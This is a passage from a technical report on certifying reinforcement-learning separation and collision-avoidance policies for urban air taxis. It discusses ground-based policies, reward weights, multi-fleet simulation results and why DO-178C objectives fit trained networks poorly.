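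The assurance level depends on the worst effect of a software error, as it does for airborne software. If a wrong instruction from the ground could cause a collision that nothing else would prevent, the software would probably need AL1. AL1 has nearly the same objectives as level A, so an applicant who moved the policy off the aircraft would still have the problem of tracing its behaviour to requirements. The move may also add a problem, because ground systems often run on commercial operating systems and databases that were not developed to AL1.

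The European guidance for U-space is more flexible. EASA asks for a documented software assurance process and recommends existing industry standards, but a provider may develop its own method. The guidance still calls for every software requirement to trace to the service specification or to a safety requirement, and to have its own analysis or test. A provider may use simulation as evidence if it shows that the simulator is close enough to real operating conditions.

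### Resolving conflicts from the ground

A learned policy on the ground could either replan flights, by proposing new routes and departure times, or send manoeuvres to aircraft already in conflict.

Replanning is much easier to approve. When a U-space provider rejects a plan, it may propose an alternative, and conventional software can check that proposal for overlaps before anyone accepts it. This check is simple geometry, so a poor proposal from the network would usually cause a delay rather than a collision. The software would also have to check other things, such as whether the taxi has enough battery for the new route.

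Under the EASA guidance, U-space providers may not give instructions such as "climb" or "hold", and they have no duty to issue advisories for resolving conflicts. The operator is responsible for separation and cannot transfer that responsibility. A ground-based policy that commands the taxis would therefore have to be part of the operator's own system. The authority would probably examine it with the control station and the aircraft, even if the operator also held a U-space certificate.

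The data would also have to arrive faster than U-space requires. Providers should deliver traffic information within five seconds in 99% of cases. Two taxis approaching head-on at 60 metres per second each would come 600 metres closer in that time, which is more than the terminal-area well-clear distance. That delay may be acceptable for planning, but a policy that works in the last half-minute needs the aircraft's own sensors or a dedicated link, with an onboard fallback.

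A ground system also concentrates the risk in one server. Taxis with an onboard policy share any flaw in its weights, but each has its own computer and sensors. A central server with a corrupted map or a frozen position feed could within seconds send wrong instructions to all 34 taxis in the air. The hazard assessment would have to treat this as a single failure that could endanger many aircraft.

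An outage can also affect other operators. If a U-space provider fails completely, the providers' agreement may let others plan flights that conflict with those it had accepted, provided the authority is satisfied that this is safe. An air taxi operator would need to make sure the agreement protects taxis already in the air.

One practical advantage of running the policy on the ground is that some updates may not need individual approval. EASA requires prior approval for changes that affect the scope of a provider's certificate or the terms of its approval, but a provider can agree a procedure for making other changes without asking each time. Retraining under such a procedure seems possible for a policy that only proposes plans, but if the policy commands aircraft, an authority would probably want to review each new set of weights.

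### How much credit planning can earn

An applicant may take credit for the conflicts that planning removes, because a lower conflict rate relaxes the risk ratio the policy must achieve. In SORA, the European risk assessment for drones, strategic measures can move a flight into a lower air risk class, which raises the maximum allowed risk ratio from 0.1 to 0.33 or 0.66. Passenger eVTOLs have no such scale, so the applicant would have to propose a figure and support it.

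Suppose planning cuts potential NMACs from one per 1,000 flight hours to the one per 10,000 assumed earlier (both rates are invented). A target of 10⁻⁷ collisions per flight hour then requires a risk ratio of 0.01 instead of 0.001.

Under ICAO's operational concept for air traffic management, collision avoidance does not count towards the level of safety required of separation, so a planning service can't accept more conflicts just because the taxis have a good collision-avoidance system. This is awkward for a single network that both keeps taxis well clear and avoids collisions, since the applicant would have to show which manoeuvres serve which function.

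Multiplying the two layers' failure rates is also valid only if the policy's risk ratio is measured on the conflicts that remain after planning. These are likely to be harder than average. They include conflicts with aircraft that have no plan or have strayed from it, and conflicts that arise when a storm makes many plans useless at once. A risk ratio measured on ordinary encounters would be too low.

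The policy itself can add to the conflicts, as taxi A did. If each avoidance manoeuvre causes k new conflicts on average, and each of those leads to another manoeuvre, then:

total conflicts = first conflicts × (1 + k + k² + …) = first conflicts ÷ (1 − k)

The formula holds only while k is below 1. If k is 0.2, the total number of conflicts rises by a quarter. If k is 0.5, the total doubles, and the required risk ratio in the example falls from 0.01 to 0.005, assuming the new conflicts are as dangerous as the first ones. If k is 0.9, the total is ten times as high, so the manoeuvres create as many conflicts as planning removed. If k is 1 or more, each conflict causes at least one more on average, and the disturbance can spread until traffic thins out.

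The value of k depends on the traffic as well as the policy. A detour that affects no other aircraft when there are 34 taxis may cross another aircraft's volume when there are 70. A standard set of two-aircraft encounters can't show this, because it contains no third aircraft whose plan the manoeuvre could disrupt. The applicant would have to simulate the planning service and the policy together, using the real service's replanning rules and alert delays.

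Larger volumes would reduce k but use more airspace. If operators reserved the crossing for a minute either side of the planned time instead of 30 seconds, taxi A could arrive a minute late and still be within its volume, but the crossing could then take at most 30 flights an hour instead of 60. Alternatively, designers could include the published plans in the policy's inputs and penalise the policy when the aircraft leaves its own volume. The penalty must be small enough that the aircraft still leaves its volume when that is the only way to avoid a collision.

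## Designing a policy that many aircraft share

A penalty for leaving the planned volume would be one term in the reward. The designers also choose the other reward terms, the observations and the allowed manoeuvres, and these choices limit what an applicant can later show.

The 2026 designs borrow much from an early system for airliners. In *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, Brittain and Wei (2019) trained one neural network to keep simulated Boeing 747s apart by changing their speeds, and every aircraft ran a copy of it. In very dense traffic, the network resolved 99.97% of conflicts at crossings and all of them at a merging point.

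### What each aircraft observes and can do

Brittain and Wei's shared policy takes as input an aircraft's own speed, acceleration and distance to its goal, plus similar values for a fixed number of the nearest aircraft. The invented taxi policy has the same structure, with four neighbours.

Newer designs describe traffic from the aircraft's own viewpoint. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026) uses inputs that include each neighbour's distance, bearing, closing speed and sideways speed. Rotating the whole map doesn't change these values, so a policy that has learned a north–south crossing can also handle an east–west one.

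The simplest policies choose only whether to slow down, hold speed or speed up. Aziz and Wei use speed changes of 5 knots. In *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*, Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden (2023) added climbs and descents between stacked lanes over New York. Some corridor policies can also turn the aircraft.

A policy that controls only speed can't resolve a head-on conflict, because slowing down only delays it. It also can't follow the rule that both aircraft turn right. It therefore depends on a route network that keeps opposing traffic apart, and the applicant would have to include that network in the conditions of approval.

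### Handling a changing number of neighbours

A network with room for four neighbours ignores the fifth. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2020) addressed this with attention, a method that combines any number of neighbours into one summary of fixed length. The network gives each neighbour a score for its relevance, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

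weight of neighbour i = exp(score i) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all neighbours

Attention summarises the neighbours' data as a weighted average, in which aircraft with higher scores get larger weights. Suppose one dangerous aircraft scores 3 and all the others score 0 (invented scores). The dangerous aircraft has a weight of 0.83 with four others present, but only 0.50 with twenty, although it is just as dangerous. The network can learn to give dangerous aircraft larger scores, but probably only for the traffic densities it was trained on. Attention therefore removes the fixed limit on neighbours but does not guarantee that the policy works with any number of them.

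Aziz and Wei use a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A list of numbers called a token represents each neighbour, and an extra token holds the aircraft's own data. Attention lets every token use information from all the others, so the network can represent how two neighbours affect each other as well as how each affects the aircraft. The network then uses the extra token to choose a manoeuvre.

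### Training together and flying separately

During training, each simulated aircraft acts on its own observations, but the training program uses all their experience to adjust one shared set of weights. In service, each aircraft carries a copy of the weights and chooses its own actions. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

Part of the network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. If a manoeuvre leads to more reward than estimated, the program makes it more likely in similar situations. A common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits the size of each update. With a typical limit of 20%, if a policy slows down 40% of the time in some situation, the update includes no further incentive to raise that above 48%.

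Training many aircraft at once is harder than training one. When one aircraft changes its behaviour, the others' earlier experience no longer describes the traffic around them, and Brittain and Wei explain that this often prevents separately trained policies from converging. A shared network reduces the problem but leaves it unclear which aircraft's actions produced a good outcome. If two air taxis pass safely, perhaps only one of them contributed. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* that their method can't separate an aircraft's own contribution from that of the aircraft it is avoiding.

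These networks output a probability for each manoeuvre, and the training program picks one at random according to those probabilities. An applicant who wants repeatable behaviour would probably make the aircraft always fly the manoeuvre with the highest probability. That changes the policy by removing the random choices, which can break a tie between two identical aircraft. The applicant should therefore run the safety tests on the version that will fly.

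### One reward function and its weights

Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, publish every weight in their reward. They trained speed-only policies for delivery drones over a suburb of Dallas. Every three seconds, each drone receives:

total reward = separation + speed limits + smoothness + arrival + time

| Situation | Reward |
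|---|---|
| Less than 100 metres from another drone (their NMAC) | −1, and the simulator removes both drones |
| Distance d between 100 and 500 metres (loss of well clear) | 0.1 × (−1 + (d − 100) ÷ 400) per step |
| Slower than about 5 metres per second | −0.001 per step |
| Within about 2.6 metres per second of top speed | −0.0001 per step |
| Speeding up or slowing down | −0.0001 per step |
| Switching to a different action | −0.00001 |
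| Arriving | +0.1 |
| Each step in the air | −0.0001 |
| Still flying after 18 minutes | −1, and the simulator removes the drone |

One minute of delay is 20 steps and carries a penalty of 0.002. If the NMAC and time terms were the only ones, a minute's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the probability of an NMAC by more than about 0.002, or one in 500. That trade-off is a poor one for an air taxi. The invented fleet's 200,000 flight hours would make 1.5 million eight-minute flights, so an extra risk of one in 500 on each would mean 3,000 NMACs a year.

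The well-clear term prevents most such trades. A single step at 300 metres incurs a penalty of 0.05, as much as 25 minutes of delay, which gives the drone a strong incentive to slow down early. However, a drone that can't get away from its neighbour could, in theory, score better by having an NMAC. At 150 metres the penalty is 0.0875 per step, which adds up to more than 1.1 after 39 seconds. An immediate NMAC loses 1 plus the arrival reward of 0.1, and then the penalties stop. The trained policies may never have learned this, but a reviewer should look for such cases.

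The 18-minute limit has a similar flaw, because exceeding it carries the same penalty as an NMAC. Waiting is also penalized, at 0.022 per minute near standstill, which is eleven times the rate for ordinary flight.

Raising the NMAC penalty to 100 and leaving the other weights unchanged would lower the threshold for a minute's delay from one in 500 to one in 50,000. Aziz and Wei use a penalty of 100 but don't publish the other weights, so readers can't calculate the trade-off from their paper. A very large penalty can also make training unstable, or produce a policy that avoids risk by hardly moving. For certification, the weights deserve the same review as any other safety parameter, even though they influence the policy's behavior without guaranteeing it.

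### How the policies perform in denser traffic

Aziz and Wei trained their policy on two routes that crossed at random angles, with up to 20 aircraft. They then tested it on three layouts not used in training for 1,000 simulated episodes, using three separately trained sets of weights. The version with one transformer layer averaged 0.002 NMACs per episode across the training and test layouts, compared with 0.027 for an older attention network. The gap was widest in the training layout with more than ten aircraft at once, where the older network averaged 0.337 and the transformer had none.

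To do this, the aircraft had to depart from their desired speed more often as traffic increased. In the same layout, they stayed within 10 knots of that speed 84% of the time with up to five aircraft, but only 49% of the time with more than ten.

The larger, three-layer network averaged 0.037 NMACs, more than the older network, possibly because it was trained too little or learned to prioritize the reward for flying at the desired speed.

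The test with random routes is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers let an aircraft leave the simulation early if it had lost separation and could slow to a stop. They did this because some layouts had no solution unless every aircraft hovered. But a real air taxi that stops in mid-air still obstructs other aircraft, and NASA's pilots failed to stay well clear far more often near hover than in cruise. Even with this allowance, aircraft controlled by the transformer spent slightly more time too close together than those controlled by the older network.

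Two studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put the aircraft in corridors. In *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors*, Aloor and Balakrishnan (2026) trained a policy with three aircraft and tested it with three, five and ten. With two consecutive corridors, aircraft were closer than 300 metres for 1% of corridor time with three aircraft, 6% with five and 17% with ten. A separate safety system would have to intervene in those periods.

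Aloor, Govada and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks*, trained a policy with five aircraft in one corridor and tested it, without retraining, on networks of up to 18 corridors. In the largest network, aircraft needed intervention 3.7% of the time with ten aircraft and 3.3% with forty. This suggests that the policy works well in larger networks, but it is weaker evidence about density, because the researchers enlarged the simulated area as they added aircraft and fed them in at a fixed rate. Where one merging point followed another, the intervention rate rose from 4.8% to 5.8%, and 12% of the forty aircraft failed to finish in time.

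The lower percentages also reflect a smaller separation distance, 150 metres instead of 300. That is just inside the horizontal limit for an NMAC, and the simulated aircraft all fly at the same altitude, so every moment that Aloor and colleagues count as needing intervention would be an NMAC unless something had intervened earlier. They present the policy as a way to organise traffic, with a separate safety system for the remaining conflicts. An applicant who adopted the policy would have to trigger that system at a much greater distance, and therefore more often.

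### How they perform with false positions

Zongo and colleagues studied what happens when satellite navigation gives wrong positions, either because signals bounce off buildings or because someone transmits false signals. They simulated Amazon delivery drones on routes that cross and then merge. At each step, the simulator replaced the true traffic picture, with probability R, with a false one whose positions could be off by up to 60 metres in each direction.

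To find a harmful false picture quickly, they used the critic. For each input x with a maximum error κ:

false x = true x − κ × sign(∂V/∂x)

V is the critic's estimate of future reward, and the derivative shows whether raising x would raise or lower it. The formula pushes every input as far as allowed in the direction that lowers V. The program then trained the policy on a mixture of true and altered inputs, rewarding it for choosing similar manoeuvres in both cases and for staying close to the original policy on true inputs. Without the reward for staying close to the original policy, training failed, and NMACs were frequent even with perfect position data.

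The original policy had almost no near mid-air collisions (NMACs) until about 25% of the pictures were false, and the retrained policy had almost none until about 35% were. When 95% were false, the original policy averaged roughly 18 NMACs per episode and the retrained policy roughly 5.

This improvement applies to a particular kind of error. The formula produces the picture that would be worst if it were true, so it tends to make traffic look more dangerous than it is. A false position that hides a converging aircraft may be a harder test. Zongo and Wei (2026) used errors of that kind in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, and cut NMACs by 90% by correcting the policy's inputs for the worst case. The errors in the training study were also independent from one second to the next, whereas a skilled attacker moves the false position away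 slowly. The study's researchers expect their advantage to shrink against a persistent attack.

### Fleets with different policies

The 60 taxis will share the sky with other companies' aircraft. Sharifi and colleagues simulated this with two fleets of ten drones each. Each learned fleet had its own policy, with no weights shared between companies. The rule-based policy, written by hand, adjusts speed according to nearby traffic. In the first three rows of the table, fleet B flies slower drones with shorter sensor range.

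| Fleet A | Fleet B | NMACs per episode of 20 flights | Average flight time, A and B (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Rules, slower drones | 0.77 | 5.88 and 7.13 |
| Learned | Learned, slower drones | 0.22 | 7.23 and 8.94 |
| Learned | Rules, slower drones | 0.006 | 6.58 and 7.60 |
| Rules | Rules | 0.53 | 5.05 and 5.05 |
| Learned | Learned | 0.30 | 7.42 and 7.54 |
| Learned | Rules | 0.14 | 5.46 and 5.02 |

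Two learned fleets had fewer NMACs than two rule-based ones, but their flights took up to 49% longer. Sharifi and colleagues call the learned fleets more efficient because they earned more reward, but that judgment depends heavily on how the reward is weighted. The NMAC rate is also much too high for a passenger service. At 0.22 NMACs per 20 flights of about eight minutes each, one occurs about every 12 flight hours, although the researchers deliberately made the routes congested.

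The safest pairing was one learned fleet with one rule-based fleet, probably because the rules stayed fixed during training and the learned policy could adapt to predictable behavior. If this holds for air taxis, learned policies may work better alongside standard avoidance equipment than alongside each other.

When the two learned fleets flew different drones, about three-quarters of the remaining NMACs were between aircraft from different companies. This doesn't prove that the companies' policies were incompatible, because one company's route joined the other's at both merging points, so many of the hardest encounters would have been between companies whatever policies they used.

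In all these runs, the learned policy flew with the partner it had trained with, but an air taxi will meet partners it has never trained with. Suppose one manufacturer's taxis have learned that, at a crossing, the aircraft with farther to go speeds up and the other slows down, while a second manufacturer's taxis have learned the opposite. Each convention works within its own fleet, so testing either fleet alone would not reveal the problem. But if a taxi from the first manufacturer has farther to go than one from the second, both speed up and reach the crossing together.

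Human pilots follow a third convention, the right-of-way rules. The reward terms published in these studies omit these rules, so a policy follows them only by chance. An applicant could add a penalty for breaking them, and would also need to test the policy against pilots who respond late or not at all.

### Secondary conflicts and retraining

Secondary conflicts, like the one taxi A caused at the crossing, can also arise along a single route. Suppose a taxi flying at 60 metres per second slows to 45 for one minute while a second taxi follows 1,500 metres behind (invented figures). If the second taxi keeps flying at 60, the gap shrinks to 600 metres, which is too close under the en route definition of well clear.

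In *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2019) proposed a measure of how avoidance affects the surrounding airspace. They used learning to correct an existing avoidance method for dense traffic, which made it more efficient while keeping it very safe. Sharifi and colleagues suspect that some of their remaining NMACs happened because one drone's manoeuvre disrupted others. Training with many aircraft at once should help, since the training then includes the consequences of the policy's own manoeuvres. Whether the policy learns to prevent secondary conflicts depends on the reward, because a policy scored only on its own aircraft has little incentive to avoid causing a conflict between two others.

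If a competitor retrains its fleet, the hypothetical operator's taxis meet different behaviour the next morning, although their own weights haven't changed. Their safety evidence then describes traffic that no longer exists, a problem that ordinary software updates seldom cause. With four manufacturers in one city, there are six pairs of different policies. Each retraining changes three of those pairs, as well as how the retrained aircraft behave with each other.

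It is also unclear who should repeat the tests. The company that made the change has the new weights but not its competitors' policies, which Sharifi and colleagues expect companies to keep private. An authority or independent laboratory could hold all the policies and test each new version against them. Another option is to require every policy to follow fixed rules, such as always giving way to traffic from the right, so that other manufacturers can rely on those rules whatever the weights are.

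### What the tests leave out

The table compares the four main 2026 experiments with the conditions an air taxi would face.

| | Air taxi over a city | Aziz and Wei | Sharifi and colleagues | Zongo and colleagues | Aloor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aircraft** | Winged passenger eVTOL | Generic aircraft that can hover | Delivery drones | Delivery drones | Simple fixed-wing model, 60 to 175 knots |
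| **Manoeuvres** | Turns, climbs, descents and speed changes | Speed only | Speed only | Speed only | Turns and speed |
| **Position errors** | Always present | None | None | Up to 60 metres in each direction | None |
| **Traffic that does not broadcast** | Possible | None | None | None | None |
| **Wind** | Stronger and less regular near buildings | Not described | Not described | In the equations, but no strength given | None |
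| **Delayed or lost messages** | Expected | None | None | None | None |

None of the four experiments used a realistic model of a passenger eVTOL, and the results from delivery drones are the hardest to transfer to one. Zongo and colleagues let a drone detect others within 500 metres. Two drones flying head-on at 20 metres per second each would close that distance in 12.5 seconds, but two air taxis at 60 metres per second each would close it in about four. The drone studies also define an NMAC as a pass within 100 metres, so they count a pass at 120 metres as safe, though it could be an NMAC by aviation's usual definition.

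Some researchers have studied the missing conditions separately. Fremond, Xu and colleagues, in *Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution under uncertain perturbations*, include crewed aircraft and drones that do not cooperate, but a central system resolves the conflicts. Brittain and colleagues added altitude errors of up to 100 feet and simulated a helicopter and an approximation of an air taxi. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) went beyond simulation and demonstrated a learned avoidance system on a full-size Cessna Caravan. An applicant can't simply combine these results, because each came from a different policy.

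The experiments also don't include a baseline without avoidance, which is required to calculate a risk ratio. They compare learned policies with other policies, or report only how often aircraft came too close. Running that baseline would take little extra work and would let an authority compare the results with the limits in detect-and-avoid standards.

Battery use is missing too. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces*, calculated how much extra energy an aircraft similar to Joby's uses when a rule-based method resolves conflicts among 10 to 60 aircraft in a sector. The median increase was below 1.5%, and a reserve of about 5% covered roughly 95% of flights, but the worst cases reached 44%. The model covers only cruise, and hovering takes far more power. A learned policy that resolves conflicts by slowing aircraft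 to a hover could have an excellent NMAC record and still leave some aircraft without enough energy to land.

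## Checking the policy against conventional software objectives

After training, the applicant has a file of weights and a small program that uses them to choose a manoeuvre, both to be installed on the aircraft. Both count as airborne software and, for the pilotless taxi, must meet level A unless an independent monitor justifies a lower level.

Applicants usually show compliance through DO-178C. According to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), it is an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one. An applicant who chooses it should satisfy every objective for the software's level.

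### From a requirement to a tested line of code

Engineers turn system requirements into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They then break these down into low-level requirements, which *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes as the detailed logic that programmers implement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that at level A, engineers must trace each system requirement down to code and tests, and each piece of code back up to the requirements.

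For a hand-written avoidance rule, the chain might look like this (all numbers are invented):

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The taxi turns right if another aircraft approaches head-on and would pass too close |
| High-level requirement | The software commands a right turn if the other aircraft is head-on, would pass within 4,000 feet and is less than 40 seconds away |
| Low-level requirement | If the headings differ by 170 to 190 degrees, the predicted miss distance is under 4,000 feet and the time is under 40 seconds, set the turn command to 20 degrees right |
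| Source code | One "if" statement with those three conditions |
| Tests | Encounters just inside and just outside each limit |

The engineers write the tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, which is the parts of the code the tests ran. Level C requires the tests to run every statement. Level B adds decision coverage, in which every decision comes out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The three conditions in the example have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC: one with all three conditions true, and three that each make a different condition false.

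If some code never runs during testing, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose. Coverage can therefore reveal behaviour that no requirement specifies.

### Where the chain breaks

If a taxi with hand-written logic wrongly turns left in a head-on encounter, an engineer can find the line of code that caused the turn, trace it to a low-level requirement, and determine whether the error is in the code or the requirement. With the learned policy, the same turn results from about 20,000 multiplications, no single one of which is at fault.

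*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives three reasons why engineers can't trace such a network. Different inputs activate different parts of it, so the effect of any one weight varies with the input. The weights come from training, not from physics or requirements. The values that pass between the layers often correspond to nothing an engineer would recognise.

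A learned policy stops meeting the conventional objectives fairly late in the chain of objectives. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) lists seven objectives for checking high-level requirements, including accuracy, consistency and traceability, and reports that a conventional system met them all. A learned policy could do nearly as well, because people still write its high-level requirements, such as a maximum risk ratio or a duty to turn right.

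Some researchers fill this gap in the requirements with training data. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built a network that finds airport signs in camera images, and counted the labelled training images as part of its requirements. Reviewers could check each image, since a person can see whether it contains a sign. Reinforcement learning has no labelled examples to review. The nearest equivalent is the reward, which ranks outcomes but does not specify the correct manoeuvre in a given encounter.

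### The objectives one by one

In the table, "in form only" means the applicant can produce the evidence, but it no longer serves its purpose. The verdicts are for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

| DO-178C objective | Levels | Trained network | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans, configuration control and quality assurance | A–D | Met | The applicant adds plans for training and records which run produced which weights |
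| High-level requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable | A–D | Met | People write and review them |
| Low-level requirements implement the high-level ones | A–C | Not met | Nothing connects "stay apart" to the individual weights |
| Source code traces to low-level requirements | A–C | In form only | The code for running a network traces, but the avoidance logic is in the weights |
| Parameter data is correct and complete | A–D | Not met | No requirement gives the right value of a weight |
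| Verification covers all parameter data | A–C | In form only | Almost any test uses almost every weight |
| The program complies with high-level requirements and is robust | A–D | In form only | Passing the tests is weak evidence about other encounters |
| Tests cover the high-level requirements | A–D | Met | Engineers can write tests for each one |
| Tests cover the low-level requirements | A–C | Not met | There are none to cover |
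| Tests achieve structural coverage | A–C | In form only | One encounter can be enough |
| The program suits the target computer, including time and memory | A–D | Met | The amount of calculation is fixed |

Many of the difficult objectives don't apply at level D. Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that their sign reader, which only read signs aloud to a pilot who could also see them, could meet all the necessary objectives at that level. However, their list omits the objective for correct parameter data, which also applies at level D. For level C and above, they name low-level requirements and structural coverage as unsolved problems. The same network would need level A or B if it steered an aircraft without a pilot, because the required level depends on the network's job, not on how well it was trained.

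### Running the network on an aircraft computer

The program that runs the weights is ordinary software that multiplies, adds and compares numbers. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) proposes developing this program under the existing standards, with its own requirements for speed and for how it loads the weights.

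The hypothetical policy's timing is easier to assure than that of much conventional software. With 25 inputs, two layers of 128 units and five outputs, the policy needs 20,224 multiplications for every decision, regardless of traffic. Even a computer that does only ten million multiplications a second would take about two milliseconds. The 20,485 weights and constants, at four bytes each, take up 82 kilobytes. Timing is harder to assure for a policy with attention, because its workload grows with the number of neighbours. The applicant would have to set a maximum number of neighbours and measure the time at that number.

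A small network also avoids the need for a dedicated machine-learning chip, which would have to be assured under DO-254, the counterpart of DO-178C for complex electronic hardware. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) explain in *ML meets aerospace* that a network can run on an existing avionics computer without new hardware approval. A dedicated chip inside that computer would need assurance to the computer's highest level, typically A, which is hard to achieve because such chips are very complex and their makers are reluctant to disclose the internal design.

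The remaining new check is to compare the network's outputs on the aircraft with those on the training computer, because the move can change its arithmetic slightly. If a climb scores 0.412 and a descent 0.411, a small rounding difference could reverse the choice. Balduzzi and colleagues reran their data on the installed networks to look for significant differences, and an applicant could do the same with recorded encounters.

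### Why full coverage means so little

The program has only a few decisions, such as whether a unit's total is negative and whether one manoeuvre scores higher than another. With 256 units in the two hidden layers, some totals will almost certainly be negative and others positive in the same encounter, so one test will usually run every line and take every decision both ways. Each decision has a single condition, so that test also achieves MC/DC, the strictest measure. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, also note that one test case can give 100% coverage of a neural network.

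The coverage would still be 100% if someone replaced the weights with random numbers and the taxi flew straight at other aircraft.

Engineers could make the measure stricter by requiring every unit to be both active and inactive at some point during testing. That would expose units that never activate but still miss most of the behaviour, which depends on combinations of active units. There are 2²⁵⁶ conceivable combinations, or about 10⁷⁷, although many can never occur. Luettig and colleagues report that treating units like lines of code does not give equivalent coverage of behaviour. Nobody has established how much coverage, by any such measure, would be enough for level A.

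### A repeatable policy with too many cases

Randomness does not explain these problems, though people often blame it. Luettig and colleagues, for instance, describe machine learning as probabilistic, using the example of a network that must recognise an object with 98% probability. That percentage describes the mix of inputs, not the network. If a frozen policy resolves 98% of 10,000 recorded encounters, it fails in the same 200 every time it meets them.

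Durand and colleagues call a model of this kind deterministic, because a given input always produces the same output. In practice, the output can still vary because of random choices left over from training, or because processors add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. Engineers can remove both causes. Sensor noise makes the inputs differ between two similar encounters, but this affects hand-written software too.

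The difficulty is the number of cases. A simplified policy might have one variable for the taxi, such as its speed, and four for each neighbour, such as distance, bearing, speed and heading. If each variable can take ten values, n neighbours give 10⁴ⁿ⁺¹ cases.

| Neighbours | Variables | Cases | Time at a million cases per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10⁵ | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 | 9 | 10⁹ | 17 minutes |
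| 3 | 13 | 10¹³ | 116 days |
| 4 | 17 | 10¹⁷ | 3,200 years |

A computer can check every case almost instantly when there is only one neighbouring aircraft. ACAS X works at about this scale, and the design that the Flight Safety Foundation describes has five state variables.

Ten thousand computers could finish the four-neighbour case in about four months, but ten values per variable are too few. If distances run up to 10 kilometres, neighbouring values are about a kilometre apart, more than six times the horizontal limit for an NMAC. Doubling the number of values for every variable multiplies the cases by 2¹⁷, or 131,072, and the same computers would need about 42,000 years. Formal proof can cover whole ranges of values rather than separate points, but only for properties that engineers can state precisely.

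Even with faster computers, the applicant would need a rule for each case to mark 10¹⁷ manoeuvres right or wrong. The right-of-way rules cover many encounters between two aircraft, but not three converging air taxis.

Hand-written avoidance logic also faces too many possible encounters to test. Chludzinski (1999), who worked on an update to TCAS, considered it impossible to test them all and sampled them instead. But the TCAS engineers could also read the rules. If one line of code commands a right turn whenever an intruder is less than 40 seconds away, a test at 20 seconds is good evidence about what happens at 25. A network might command a right turn at 20 and 30 seconds but a left turn at 25.

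### Treating the weights as a data file

DO-178C allows software to load its settings from a separate file, called a parameter data item. A network's weights fit this description well. Luettig and colleagues exported theirs this way, and the avionics also load the ACAS X table as data.

Two objectives apply to such a file. A short paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software (2022), a joint user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, quotes the first and compares it with the second. Under the first, the file must have the structure that the high-level requirements define and contain nothing extra, and each element must "have the correct value". The second requires verification to cover every element. The forum compares this to structural coverage.

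An ACAS X unit is correct if its outputs match the published ones, which an engineer can check. For a learned policy, the applicant can check that the file has 20,485 numbers in the right order and that nobody has altered them since approval. These checks show that the taxi is carrying the approved file, but not that the policy avoids collisions reliably.

An individual weight has no single correct value, because engineers can swap two units in a layer, along with all their weights, without changing the network's output. The 128 units in one layer can be arranged in more than 10²¹⁵ ways, and each arrangement gives a different weight file but the same behaviour.

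This route works better when a network imitates an existing system whose outputs can serve as the correct answers. An ACAS Xu network, for example, can be compared entry by entry with the table it imitates. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a cruise-altitude adviser from Collins Aerospace in which a compact network replaces a slow algorithm. The FAA approved an issue paper setting out how to show compliance, but the function is only level D and a pilot decides whether to follow the advice. A policy that learned to handle four neighbours from rewards alone has no such reference for comparison.

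### Qualifying the training software

DO-330 sets out how to qualify a software tool, which means showing that engineers can rely on its output without checking it. Applicants use it for tools such as code generators. One argument is that if the training program were also qualified, the weights it produces would not need to trace to requirements.

Under the FAA's circular, a tool that produces part of a level A program needs qualification level 1, the strictest of five. For the taxi, the tools needing level 1 would probably include the simulator, the reward calculation and the machine-learning libraries, most of which were not developed for aviation.

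Even if the training software could be qualified, that would not show that the policy it produces is correct. A code generator has a defined translation for each element of its input, so a correct generator produces correct code. A training algorithm only searches for weights that earn a high reward. Even without programming errors, it can return a policy that turns left into traffic because the reward was badly chosen or the simulator rarely produced that encounter. Qualification would be useful for catching a reward with the wrong sign, but it would not catch a bad policy produced by a correctly written program.

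Balduzzi and colleagues point out that testing the installed network reduces the need to prove the training software correct, so that effort is better spent on the testing tools. A tool that can do no harm other than failing to detect an error needs only qualification level 5, even for level A software. If the applicant also relies on it to skip other checks, it needs qualification level 4.

### Arguing from the Overarching Properties

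Durand and colleagues would give up tracing inside the network and judge the network by its performance, much as engineers qualify hardware. But their example is a vision system that does not operate the controls, and conventional software both limits and monitors its output. A policy that flies the avoidance manoeuvre itself would need a stronger argument.

The Overarching Properties are an attempt to give such arguments a structure. A working group developed them with NASA and the FAA as three things an applicant must show:

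- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people actually want.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
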